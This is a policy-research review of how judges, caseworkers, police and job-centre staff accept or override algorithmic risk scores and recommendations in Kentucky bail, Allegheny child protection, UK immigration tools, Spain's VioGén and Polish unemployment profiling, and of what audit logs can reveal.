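Some of the high-skill judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from better predictions. They set money bail less often and ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems more often. If those conditions helped defendants stay out of trouble, these judges' defendants would have had lower misconduct rates even if the judges had released the same people as their colleagues. An override policy that taught officials to choose cases better would then miss part of what the good judges were doing. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, accepts that the better judges may be good at picking out relevant signals but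 calls the evidence suggestive because there were only 62 judges.

Judges in this court also had little opportunity to use professional judgement. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, and rarely asked the defendant a question during it. Hearings were held by video link and lasted under five minutes. The study therefore shows how judges used a few extra lines on a form, but not what an official learns from half an hour with a claimant, though the research on interviews that Grove and colleagues reviewed gives little reason to expect much better decisions from such a meeting.

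### Recommendations and reasons in Kentucky

Whereas Angelova and colleagues study whether overrides are right, research on Kentucky examines why judges follow recommendations. The state has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides? How algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. Until 2011, an official could read the judge a risk level over the telephone without giving any advice. In June of that year, a new law introduced a recommendation of release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. Because the state did not change how it calculated risk, Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it.

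The law gave no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so they serve as a comparison group. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

Albright then compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Scores ran from 0 to 24, and the recommendation applied only to scores of 13 or lower. Defendants with 13 points differ little from those with 14. After the law, scoring just under the line raised the chance of release without money bail by 12.7 percentage points. Before the law, it had raised that chance by 6.5 percentage points, partly because judges heard the word "moderate" instead of "high". The difference, 6.2 percentage points, is the law's effect on these borderline defendants.

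Part of that may still be due to the prediction, because the law also required judges to consider risk levels, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges used risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law, and on that basis attributes between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points to the recommendation alone. This is a relative increase of 30% to 40%, since only 16% of defendants just above the line avoided money bail.

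A simpler check supports the same conclusion. People arrested for a minor offence with no risk factors are obviously low-risk, so a recommendation gives the judge no new information about them. The share of this group released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

A judge who wanted to depart from the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words to the official on the telephone, such as "flight risk", were enough. On Albright's figures, judges still required money from about half of the defendants for whom the law recommended otherwise (31% plus 15 points, or 46%, did not have to pay, which leaves 54%). A duty to give reasons does not stop overrides when the reason can be two words long and nobody rejects it.

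It is harder to tell whether the duty deterred any overrides. The recommendation and the duty to explain a departure arrived together, so the 30% to 40% figure includes any effect of the duty. Albright attributes the increase to blame. In the model, a judge who releases someone without money bail is criticized if that person misses court or commits a crime, but less so if she was following a recommendation. Suppose that she receives 1 unit of criticism for jailing a defendant and 5 units for such misconduct after a release, and that money bail leads to jail half the time. She will release without money bail only if the chance of misconduct is below 10%. If the recommendation halves the criticism for misconduct, the limit rises to 20%.

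This explanation fits the numbers, but Albright did not measure blame. Judges may also have changed their behaviour because the legislature had told them what it wanted, or because following the default was easier. Albright's descriptions of the cause have varied. A 2024 draft, which reported an effect of 50%, used the phrase "reputational cover"; the 2025 version refers to reduced liability, and an undated abstract refers only to changes in the cost of certain decisions. If Ozer and colleagues are right that the public blames a judge about equally whether or not she followed the algorithm, Kentucky's judges were expecting protection from blame that they would not have received.

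Elections test the blame theory more directly. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so agreeing with the algorithm more often under scrutiny did not make the judges' decisions noticeably better. However, nervous judges might detain more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm, so they may have feared bad headlines rather than the override itself.

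### Race and the effect on jail in Kentucky

Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores, according to Albright's slides on the research. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, writes that as a result, a reform meant to reduce the use of bail widened the racial gap in pretrial release. Riley (2024) also cites evidence that judges' overrides tend to favour white defendants.

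Defendants with identical scores can face different charges, which the judge also hears. The gap could also grow without any judge treating two defendants differently, if judges in mostly white rural counties followed the recommendation closely and judges in cities did not. White defendants would then gain more across the state as a whole. Under either explanation, the algorithm recommended leniency on equal terms, and Black defendants lost some of it when officials used their discretion. This is a serious problem for the idea that an override is a safeguard.

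The tools changed incarceration less than they changed bail decisions. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concludes that the tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, although they recommended less of it for many defendants, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the advice. This need not contradict Albright. If most of the defendants whom judges newly excused from money bail could have paid it, many decisions would have changed while the jails stayed about as full.

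### Probation officers and sentencing judges

American federal probation officers, who work for an agency and have a manager, use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to decide how closely to supervise someone after a conviction. They can move a person to a different risk level if they disagree with the score. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) found that nearly all overrides moved people to a higher level, many of them people convicted of sex offences, and that the adjusted levels predicted reoffending less well than the original scores.

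This result is weaker evidence against overrides than it seems, for two reasons. Close supervision may prevent some of the offences officers feared, so a correct override will look like a false alarm. An officer may also raise a sex offender's risk level because a new offence would be very harmful, even if she agrees that it is unlikely, and a measure of how well risk levels predict reoffending will count that as an error. Neither reason explains why officers almost never lowered anyone's risk level. If they were correcting the tool's errors in both directions, they should have found some people to be safer than their scores suggested. The pattern fits defensive decisions better, because a probation officer may have to explain why she relaxed supervision of someone who then offended, but will rarely have to explain why she watched a harmless person too closely.

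The bail study shows the same tendency. Before the judge saw a case, a pretrial officer could advise overriding the algorithm if a supervisor agreed. Officers did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention.

In sentencing, an override can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. Virginia gave judges a score that predicted reoffending, and *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so following the scores fully would have meant longer sentences for them. Pruss recounts that judges systematically departed from the recommendations and avoided some of that harm. These overrides would count as mistakes in a study that measured only reoffending. But many people think a young offender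 deserves a lighter sentence, and a sentencing judge, unlike a bail judge, may take that into account.

### Allegheny County's screening tool

Child protection is closer to ordinary administration than bail is. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners take reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" a report, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. Since 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records, that estimates the risk that a child will later be removed from home.

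For most scores, the screener decides whether to screen in the report. If the score is high enough, the system marks the report as a mandatory screen-in. The screener can still screen it out, but this requires a supervisor's approval and therefore more work.

For a time, a software fault in the live system miscalculated some of the inputs to the score, so screeners saw wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with those shown. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

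This is the best evidence that officials doing their normal work do not simply accept a tool's output. Screeners could not tell a wrong score from a right one by its appearance, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family in the county's records. So they had other evidence to go on, unlike the students in Skitka's simulator who never looked at the gauges.

Screeners can agree with correct scores more often than with wrong ones without spotting any errors. A screener who ignored the tool and judged each report sensibly would show the same pattern, because correct scores reflect the same facts that she has in front of her. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that decisions changed when the county introduced the tool, which partly answers this objection because it suggests that at least some screeners were using it. The safest reading is that screeners weighed the score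 alongside their own view of the case, which was enough to limit the damage when the score was wrong.

After the county introduced the tool, a larger share of screened-in reports led to services for the family. *The State of AI Ethics Report* (October 2020) takes this as proof that screeners and tool together did better than either alone. A before-and-after comparison cannot show that, because the county never let the tool decide by itself and other things may have changed over the same period.

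*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines racial disparities in four years of screening decisions. If decisions had followed the score alone, the share of Black children screened in would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With screeners deciding, the gap was 9 points. The main finding held when the researchers later repeated the analysis with updated data from the county. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes it as ironic that an agency adopted an algorithm to improve decisions and then relied on its call screeners to reduce the algorithm's bias.

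The 20-point gap is an estimate for a hypothetical system, since the tool leaves most decisions to the screener and the researchers had to supply a rule that turned scores into decisions. It also doesn't show which decisions were correct. Screeners may have spared Black families needless investigations, missed some children in danger, or both. This is hard to determine from records because nobody investigates the families that the county screens out, a limitation similar to the one in bail records. The researchers' interviews with the screeners help explain how they made their decisions, but don't show whether those decisions were right.

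*Better Together?* (2025) found, in an experiment at another child protection agency, that workers investigated low-risk Black children less disproportionately when they had access to a risk score than when they did not. It suggests that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of with a stereotype. This result is compatible with the Allegheny finding that workers narrowed a gap the algorithm alone would have produced, because the experiment compared workers who had the score with workers deciding without it. The two findings suggest that an agency cannot know in advance whether overrides will help a minority or hurt it, as they did in Kentucky.

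### Whether approval steps stop overrides

Officials do override algorithmic recommendations even when they need approval or must give a reason. Allegheny's screeners departed from high scores although a supervisor had to agree, pretrial officers obtained approval to recommend an override in about 8% of cases, and Kentucky's judges gave reasons and overrode about half of the lenient recommendations. Critics of override screens often claim that such requirements turn the power to override into a formality, which is false if taken literally.

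The same evidence is compatible with a weaker claim, that these steps prevent some overrides. Nobody has reported how often Allegheny's screeners would have screened out high-scoring families if they had not needed approval. Comparing reports just above and just below the mandatory score would not isolate the effect of requiring approval, because the "mandatory" label starts at the same score and a label can affect decisions by itself. In the bail study, release rates fell by 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain, although judges did not need anyone's approval. An agency could measure the effect of requiring approval by keeping the label on all high-scoring cases and requiring approval in a random half of them.

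Approval could even encourage some overrides. In the earlier model of blame, an official who faced 10 units of blame for either mistake and 1 unit of paperwork for an override had to be 55% sure that the recommendation was wrong. Approval might double the paperwork to 2, but a supervisor who signs the form also shares the blame. If that halves the blame for a mistaken override to 5, the threshold falls to 47%. A screener whose supervisor is approachable and knows the work may well find it easier to screen out a family with a high score than a screener who decides alone. If the supervisor resents every request, the blame will stay high and approval will discourage overrides, as critics fear.

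The direction of an override probably matters more than how many people must approve it. Pretrial officers who needed approval to override did so almost entirely in favour of detention, presumably because a supervisor risks little by agreeing to detain someone. An approval step may therefore let cautious overrides through easily and hold up lenient ones. A single total would hide this difference, so agencies should count overrides in each direction separately.

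### From judges to civil servants

Most of the strongest evidence is about judges, who differ from caseworkers in ways that affect the results. Judges are used to independence and have no line manager who counts their overrides, and in these courts almost nothing discouraged them from departing from a recommendation. An 18% override rate among judges is therefore a poor guide to what to expect in a benefits office with targets. Some judges have to face voters, which few civil servants do, but a caseworker who worries about her supervisor may respond to scrutiny in much the same way as a judge before an election.

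The tasks also differ, since caseworkers mostly establish facts, whereas bail judges make predictions. A caseworker can confirm the warehouse worker's income from pay stubs, but no document can show a judge whether a defendant will come to court. There is no reason to assume that nine out of ten caseworkers would do worse than the algorithm when they override it on evidence like pay stubs. The bail results are a more relevant warning when caseworkers do make predictions, such as which claimants might be committing fraud.

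Call screeners and probation officers are the closest match because they are salaried staff with supervisors and heavy caseloads. There is less evidence on them, and it is mixed. Screeners in Allegheny seem to have reduced the effect of the tool's errors, while federal probation officers seem to have added some errors of their own.

The finding most likely to apply in other settings is that individuals differ widely. Angelova and colleagues found that judges with the same release rate had very different results, and concluded that no single policy on overrides would suit all of them. A ban on overrides would have improved the decisions of most judges in the city they studied but worsened those of the best ones.

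A benefits agency could test this on its own staff more easily than a court can. If claims go to whichever caseworker is free, each caseworker's claims will be roughly comparable, as the judges' cases were. The agency can also have a second team re-examine a random sample of refusals and approvals. It can check a refused claimant's entitlement against her pay stubs, whereas bail researchers have to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

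## What manuals and audits show about override screens and logs

Court and probation records show what officials decided, but not what their screens required them to do. Training manuals and other internal documents can show this. In Britain, the Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which picks out migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year making freedom of information requests and complained to the regulator before the department released documents about how the tool works.

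According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* (2024), the training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens could stay in Britain after Brexit. The department still refuses to list the decisions on which IPIC makes recommendations, arguing that migrants would use the list to game the system. Privacy International replies that nobody could do so just by knowing what kinds of recommendation the system makes. That seems right, although publishing the exact conditions that trigger a recommendation would be riskier.

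### Accepting, rejecting and holding a recommendation

IPIC is simpler than Privacy International's term "AI tool" might suggest. In correspondence with the Home Office, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, quotes the department's description of IPIC as a set of business rules. These rules, it says, include or exclude records on certain conditions and then recommend the next immigration action to consider. The department says IPIC "is not trained", so it does not learn from past cases. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and staff receive them in order of priority.

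An official then accepts the recommendation to indicate that the action is appropriate, or rejects it to indicate that it is not. The manuals also allow her to put it on hold, which makes sense when a document is missing but also lets an official who has doubts avoid a rejection. If she accepts 80 recommendations out of 100, rejects five and holds 15, her acceptance rate is 80% if the held recommendations are counted and 94% if they are not.

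The rules start from what the Home Office calls the "widest possible pool of records". Rules this broad should select many people for whom the action is wrong, unless managers narrow the results a great deal. Rejections should therefore be fairly common, and a very high acceptance rate would be more worrying here than for a tool that selects cases narrowly.

The screen makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it, because only an official who rejects one has to explain why. Accounts of the manuals differ on whether she must write the explanation in her own words, which affects how strongly the requirement deters rejections. Ticking a reason on a list takes seconds. If writing one takes two minutes, an official who rejects 15 recommendations in a day spends half an hour on explanations she could have avoided by accepting them all.

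Officials can also change a rejection for longer than they can change an acceptance. Privacy International counts this among the features that push officials towards accepting, and it does give them more time to switch to accepting a recommendation than to switch to rejecting one. But the difference may have a practical reason, since accepting a recommendation can start enforcement, while rejecting it leaves things as they were. The longer period could even encourage rejections, because an unsure official may prefer the choice she has longer to undo.

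IPIC produces activity reports for managers, and the Home Office keeps recommendations for at least five years, which helps migrants who challenge decisions late. IPIC holds an official's explanation when she rejects a recommendation to deport a migrant, but it need not hold one when she accepts. The migrant most needs her reasons when she accepts, because he may want to challenge the decision. They may still be in the case notes or the decision letter, which someone would have to search separately.

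### The Home Office's defence of the screen

The Home Office says that explanations for rejections help it find faults in the rules and the data. This is a good reason to collect them, because IPIC does not learn by itself and a person has to find and rewrite faulty rules. If forty officials reject the same kind of recommendation because the migrant in each case has already left the country, the department knows which rule or database to check.

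Privacy International refers to thousands of immigration enforcement cases in which records listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. But officials' explanations for rejecting recommendations reveal only the faults they notice. To find the others, the department would have to examine some accepted recommendations too. It could ask officials to explain briefly a random one in twenty acceptances, which would add little work and make the record less one-sided.

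The department also says that a member of staff considers every recommendation and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. The absence of targets removes one source of pressure, but if the activity reports break down each official's decisions, a manager can still see who rejects more than her colleagues and ask her about it. The department's statement also doesn't cover how long staff take to consider a recommendation or whether they open the file.

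Privacy International asks what would stop officials with large backlogs from approving recommendations without scrutiny. If the threshold model is right, the extra work of explaining a rejection would change only close decisions, unless officials also expect more blame for rejecting than for accepting. The manuals don't show how officials respond in practice because they describe only the screen. An official may find the explanation a nuisance and still reject the recommendation, as Kentucky's judges often did when they had to give a reason.

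### Privacy International's complaint

Privacy International complained to the ICO on 18 August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses to review the electronic monitoring of migrants. Computer Weekly describes the complaint as a 94-page legal submission. According to Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, officials receive unclear and inconsistent guidance, and "design nudges" encourage them to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The group also argues that human review may sometimes be so limited that the decisions are effectively automated, which data protection law restricts.

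As of 30 May 2026, Privacy International's page on the complaint reported no ruling, so the claims about nudges remain one side's reading of the disclosed documents. The evidence that a one-sided reason requirement exists is stronger than the evidence of its effect, and a ruling on whether the tools are lawful might not measure that effect.

### A review tool that never recommends ending monitoring

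The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT) covers people on immigration bail whom the Home Office tracks electronically, for example with GPS ankle tags. The tool cannot recommend ending monitoring, so an official who decides to end it is never following the tool's recommendation.

This may matter more than a box for entering reasons. On IPIC, an official who thinks the tool is wrong has a button for saying so, and another official may reach the same result by accepting the tool's recommendation. With EMRT, officials end monitoring only when they think of it themselves. An official working through a long list of reviews could easily come to treat the choices on the screen as the only ones.

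Officials withdrew monitoring in 0.9% of the reviews counted in mid-2023. If each person had four reviews a year, each with the same independent 0.9% chance of withdrawal, about 3.6% of people would come off monitoring in a year. Withdrawal was therefore possible but rare, though the figure does not show that the tool made it rare.

Officials may have believed that monitoring was justified in nearly all of these cases, or that the law left them little choice. People for whom monitoring was clearly unsuitable may also have had it ended in another way, such as through a legal challenge. The withdrawal rate could be compared with the rate for similar people before the tool arrived, or in an office that did not use it. A better test would be for the Home Office to add "consider ending monitoring" as a recommendation for a random half of the cases that meet an agreed condition, such as a year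 without a breach. If withdrawals rose sharply in that half, the missing option would be part of the explanation.

### VioGén and the 95% acceptance rate

In Spain, the debate about overrides has centred on a number rather than on the override screen. Police there use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire about the violence, the suspect and the woman's circumstances. The system turns the answers into a risk level, which determines how much protection the police give her. For years the levels were "not appreciable", low, medium, high and extreme.

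Critics often point out that officers leave VioGén's risk level unchanged in about 95% of cases. The figure appears to come from the Spanish authorities. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, helped to make it well known but could not have calculated it, because its external audit had no access to the system's records.

Sources conflict on whether officers may change the level in either direction or only raise it, which affects how to interpret the 95% acceptance rate. If VioGén got the level wrong in 10% of cases, half too high and half too low, a perfect officer who could move the level both ways would accept 90% of the results. A perfect officer who could only raise it would correct the 5% that were too low but have to leave the 5% that were too high, and so would accept 95%. Under these assumptions, the rate that critics cite as evidence of blind deference could come from flawless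 officers or from careless ones who raised the level in a random 5% of cases.

Allowing officers only to raise the level makes sense if underestimating the danger is much worse than overestimating it. But it prevents them from moving protection from a woman who does not need it to one who does. An officer who thinks a level is too high can still change the woman's answers to the questionnaire, and the log will not record the change as an override.

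The questionnaire itself requires judgement, because an officer has to decide whether a threat was serious or a suspect unusually jealous, often from the account of a frightened woman who has just been attacked. If she leaves something out, the officer may accept a low risk level that the formula calculated correctly from incomplete answers. A study of overrides would miss that mistake, because the officer had no reason to change the result.

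The Eticas audit was better suited to finding problems of this kind than to measuring how common they are. It drew on public statistics and on interviews, including with women who had been through the system. These women can explain that they did not understand a question or felt too upset to answer it properly, but a small group of volunteers cannot show how often this happens across Spain. Cases where a woman was killed after receiving a low score cannot show this either, unless researchers also know how many women with the same score came to no harm.

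Spain overhauled the system in 2025 and dropped the "not appreciable" level, so the lowest result is now low risk. This protects some women whose danger the old system underestimated, even if no officer notices the mistake. It also makes acceptance rates from before and after the change hard to compare. Officers who used to raise a woman's rating from "not appreciable" to low no longer need to, so the acceptance rate can rise even if they are as attentive as before.

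### Log data that could show the effect of a screen

An agency that already keeps an audit trail could test whether its screen discourages overrides. The most direct way would be to ask officials for reasons only when they reject a recommendation in a random half of cases, and whether they accept or reject it in the other half. If officials rejected 5% of recommendations in the first half and 7% in the second, the agency would need about 2,200 recommendations in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is a small trial for a large department. It would need more if a few officials handled most of the cases.

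More rejections would not necessarily mean better decisions, so a second team would again have to check a sample of the cases without seeing the recommendation. The experiment would also show whether officials who had to explain an acceptance took more care or just entered a perfunctory reason such as "agree".

Even without an experiment, ordinary log data can help show whether officials review recommendations. Timestamps show how long an official had a recommendation on screen before deciding, and a record of which documents she opened shows whether she could have checked the facts. Neither proves that she thought about the case, and a quick acceptance may be reasonable when the case is simple. But if an official accepts hundreds of recommendations, each within a few seconds and without opening a file, it is hard to believe that she considers each one on its merits.

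Data faults can also serve as a test. If the Home Office discovers that a group of records had the wrong immigration status, it can look up every recommendation that relied on them and count how many of them officials accepted. De-Arteaga and colleagues used a software fault in Allegheny County similarly. The department would need a copy of the data as the official saw it at the time, because if the log contained only the corrected record, her acceptance would look foolish or her rejection arbitrary.

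The agency should also log each change of decision, with its date and direction, instead of overwriting the first choice with the last. Suppose an official rejects a recommendation on Monday, her manager sees the activity report on Wednesday, and she accepts the recommendation on Thursday. A log that keeps only her final choice would show an ordinary acceptance. One such reversal does not prove that she was pressured, since she may have received a new document, but a regular pattern of reversals after managers' reports would be evidence of pressure that would not appear in any manual.

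### Software that leaves no override to log

Some software influences a decision without making a recommendation that an official could reject. The electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which the US Social Security Administration introduced for disability claims, guides an examiner through the analysis that the rules require. As the examiner answers, the software rules out some lines of reasoning. For instance, if a certain finding ends the analysis under the rules, software of this kind can skip the questions that would have come next.

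This can prevent mistakes, because disability rules are complicated and an examiner who skips a step may refuse someone who qualifies. But if the designers misread a rule, as the designers of the Dutch student grant system did, the screen may have no place for the argument she wants to make. The log will then contain a complete and orderly analysis, with no sign that she would have preferred a different one.

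The nearest thing to an override in such a system is to go back and change an earlier answer. An examiner who thinks a result is wrong may do this until the software lets her continue, either because she has noticed a real mistake or because she is fitting the facts to the result she thinks is right. An agency that records these changes could look for questions that examiners often revise just after seeing where their answer led, since the software and the examiners' judgement are most likely to conflict there.

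The Home Office has tested a language model that summarises interviews with asylum applicants. The summary does not recommend whether to grant asylum, and the official still decides. In the pilot, the Home Office removed 9% of the summaries because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. It estimated that the tool saved 23 minutes per case.

The 9% figure combines two different faults. An official can notice a missing reference from the summary alone, but she has to read the transcript to find a wrong sentence. Because the Home Office removed the faulty summaries from the pilot, the time saving does not account for the time spent dealing with them. In normal use, at the same error rate, an official who handled 200 cases a year would receive about 18 faulty summaries without knowing which ones they were. If she checked every summary against the full transcript,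 she could lose most of the 23 minutes.

Omissions are probably more dangerous than mistakes that contradict the rest of the file. If an applicant mentions in passing that the police came to her sister's house after she fled, and the summary leaves this out, the official may find the account too thin and refuse the claim. The summary made no recommendation and the official didn't knowingly ignore any evidence, so the audit trail will show the decision as entirely the official's own.

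An agency can still measure this influence if it keeps the summary, the transcript and a record of which parts of the transcript the official opened. For the same past cases, it could give some officials the summary and others only the transcript, then compare their decisions. Where the two groups disagreed, a reviewer could check whether the summary had left out or distorted something that mattered. Asking officials to rate the summaries would take less work, but an official who has read only the summary cannot report what is missing from it.

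## What officials say about overriding

An official who doubts a recommendation but accepts it leaves the same log entry as one who agrees with it, so researchers have to ask officials for their reasons or watch them at work to tell the two apart. The most detailed research of this kind comes from Poland, where job centres used a computer tool between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups.

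### Three profiles for the unemployed

Before 2014, Polish officials gave priority for training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs to groups named in law, such as young people, single parents and the long-term unemployed. Critics said practice differed from place to place and that officials favoured people who would find work easily anyway. The labour ministry responded with "profiling". *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) describes how policymakers contrasted the tool's "objective" results with the "subjective" assessments of job centre staff.

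The tool was a questionnaire with 24 questions. The computer filled in eight of them from registration data, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, and a job centre counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points, and all women received one point for being women. A higher total supposedly meant the person was harder to employ. Civil servants wrote most of the questions and a statistician later revised them slightly, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020).

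The total determined a person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for. The shares in the table come from Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018).

| Profile | Points | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 22 or fewer | 2% | Mainly job placement, with some profile II services in justified cases |
| II | 23 to 59 | 65% | The widest range, including training, apprenticeships, subsidised jobs and business grants |
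| III | 60 or more | 33% | Outsourced services and two special programmes, which job centres rarely offered |

People in Profile III could not get most of the help, but they kept their free health insurance without having to look for work. Some had registered only for the insurance.

A single answer could change a person's profile. One question asked whether the person expected to find work soon. The answer "The employment agency should find me work" was worth 7 points, while having a chance but needing the agency's support was worth none. If a man with 55 points from his other answers said he was counting on the job centre to find him something, the counsellor could reasonably choose either answer. The first would put him in profile III with 62 points, and the second would leave him in profile II, where he could apply for training.

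People being profiled could not correct the answers a counsellor chose for them, because the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its possible answers in case people lied to get a better profile. One man told the researchers he had not known he was being profiled. People also had no right to appeal the result, so the counsellor's power to change it was their main protection.

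### Why counsellors rarely changed a profile

A counsellor who disagreed with the computer's profile could choose another but had to type a justification. The screen also warned that the system recorded all such changes. According to the ministry's figures, counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles.

The same figures show that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, which is compatible with only 0.58% of profiles being changed. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If counsellors profiled each person once, 0.58% comes to between one and two changes per counsellor, or just under three per counsellor who had made any. Few counsellors can therefore have changed profiles often.

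Counsellors accepted the other results despite their criticisms of the tool. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. An office can find a tool useless even if its results are right, since it may only confirm what the counsellor already knew. But *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, which automation bias alone does not explain very well.

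AlgorithmWatch gives two reasons for the reluctance: most staff lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The ministry's data support the first reason. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. At one understaffed office studied for a 2015 report by the digital rights foundation Panoptykon, staff saw 60 to 70 people a day.

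Lack of time can prevent an override in two ways. A counsellor who spends 20 seconds on each question may never discover that the result is wrong. If she does, spending two minutes on a written justification would extend a four-minute interview to six. More staff would help with both problems, while removing the written justification would help only with the second.

Counsellors' fear of supervisors is harder to interpret. It fits the defensive decisions that managers in the German survey reported, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska add that the ministry could also check the changes and the reasons for them. Interviews are good evidence that counsellors had this fear but weak evidence of how often supervisors reprimanded anyone, because a few stories can frighten a whole office.

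The interviews cannot isolate the effect of logging. The log, the warning and the written justification appeared together on the same screen in every office, so there were no offices without them to compare. A counsellor who blames the log may be right, but she cannot know what she would have done without it. She may also prefer to tell a researcher that the ministry was watching than to admit that she had not looked closely at the case.

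The government wanted the tool to advise counsellors, who would have the final say, but it also wanted decisions to be more uniform. These aims conflicted, because a counsellor who often changed profiles would have made decisions less uniform. According to Niklas, who also wrote the AlgorithmWatch article, many counsellors treated the computer as the final decision-maker, others used its result as one part of a broader diagnosis, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. AlgorithmWatch attributes much of this variation to the culture of the local office.

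Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, uses the Polish case to argue that research on human oversight has paid too much attention to the limits of people's thinking. The paper groups the other influences into four types: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. This is a useful correction to the laboratory studies, but it does not show which influence matters most, and in Poland they all operated at once. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in welfare, similarly observes that new systems often arrive with changes in caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities. This makes it hard to attribute a change in their behaviour to the software.

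Poland abolished profiling in 2019, after the Constitutional Court had ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data it used.

### Changing the answers instead of the profile

The log covered only changes a counsellor made after the computer calculated a profile, but she had already made many decisions by then. She could read a question aloud or explain it in her own words, and she sometimes skipped one because she thought she knew the answer. If someone would move abroad only for a good salary, she had to decide whether that counted as being ready to move.

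Some answers did not fit the form. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work, but its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record, though people mentioned both repeatedly. Some counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that they chose the nearest available answer. For a homeless man, one counsellor would select "too much competition" if employers wanted an address, or a lack of job-seeking skills if the problem was hygiene. Others asked further questions until they found a difficulty that was on the list, such as poor health. A third approach was to make sure that a homeless man ended up in profile III whatever his score.

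Only part of this is hidden overriding. A counsellor overrides the computer when she picks an answer to get a particular profile. If she just picks the nearest answer, as any form requires, she may not care which profile results. The counsellors who adjusted profiles to people's expectations, and those who made sure that a homeless man went into profile III, departed from the tool's assessment. If they did so by choosing answers that produced the profile they wanted, the log would show that they had accepted the computer's result.

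These departures could help or harm people. A counsellor might use profile III to spare a seriously ill woman from pointless job applications. She might also use it to get rid of difficult clients, since some offices saw people in profile III only twice a year and those in profile II as often as once a week. One counsellor considered it a big advantage that she did not have to "take care of" people in profile III. She said this left her more time for people she could help. That may be true, but it also gave her a reason not to question a high score.

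Managers had their own way around the profiles. Offices with better employment results received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses. The law allowed them to give profile II services to someone in profile I in exceptional cases, and one manager told staff to look for such people because they would raise the office's results. He called this picking raisins. The practice was legal, but it brought back the favouritism towards easy cases that profiling was supposed to end. It also left the profile unchanged, so it could not appear in the override rate.

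The 0.58% is therefore a minimum for how often counsellors departed from the tool, and nobody knows how much higher the true figure is. Researchers can learn from interviews that a workaround exists, and sometimes why, but not how many of the country's counsellors use it. The people who describe one may be unusually inventive or frank.

The scores might be used to estimate how often counsellors chose answers to reach a particular profile. Profile III starts at 60 points, so three points would move a person with 57 into it or a person with 62 out of it. If counsellors often chose answers this way, unusually many totals would lie just on one side of that threshold and unusually few just on the other. The test would be weaker if counsellors did not know what each answer was worth. It would work best on data from before a court ordered the ministry to disclose the scoring in 2016, because some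 unemployed people later used the published rules to influence their own results.

Hidden overrides also damage the data. A ministry that looked up why people could not find work would see "too much competition" where the counsellor had heard "I have nowhere to live". Adding homelessness to the list would have been an easy improvement, but the ministry could not have seen from the completed questionnaires that anyone needed it.

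### Social workers who combine the tool with their own judgement

For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services at four sites for about an hour each. Between them, they used three tools, one American and two British. Snow asked how they used their tool and had them talk through three realistic cases.

Nine of the 13 officials combined the tool's advice with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". They were willing to change a decision because of the tool but did not always do so. Five largely ignored it and only one deferred to it. (The total is 15 because two people fitted two categories.) Many of the nine used the tool to check their own judgement. One said that when she had decided not to respond to a report and then saw a high score, she would look at the report again.

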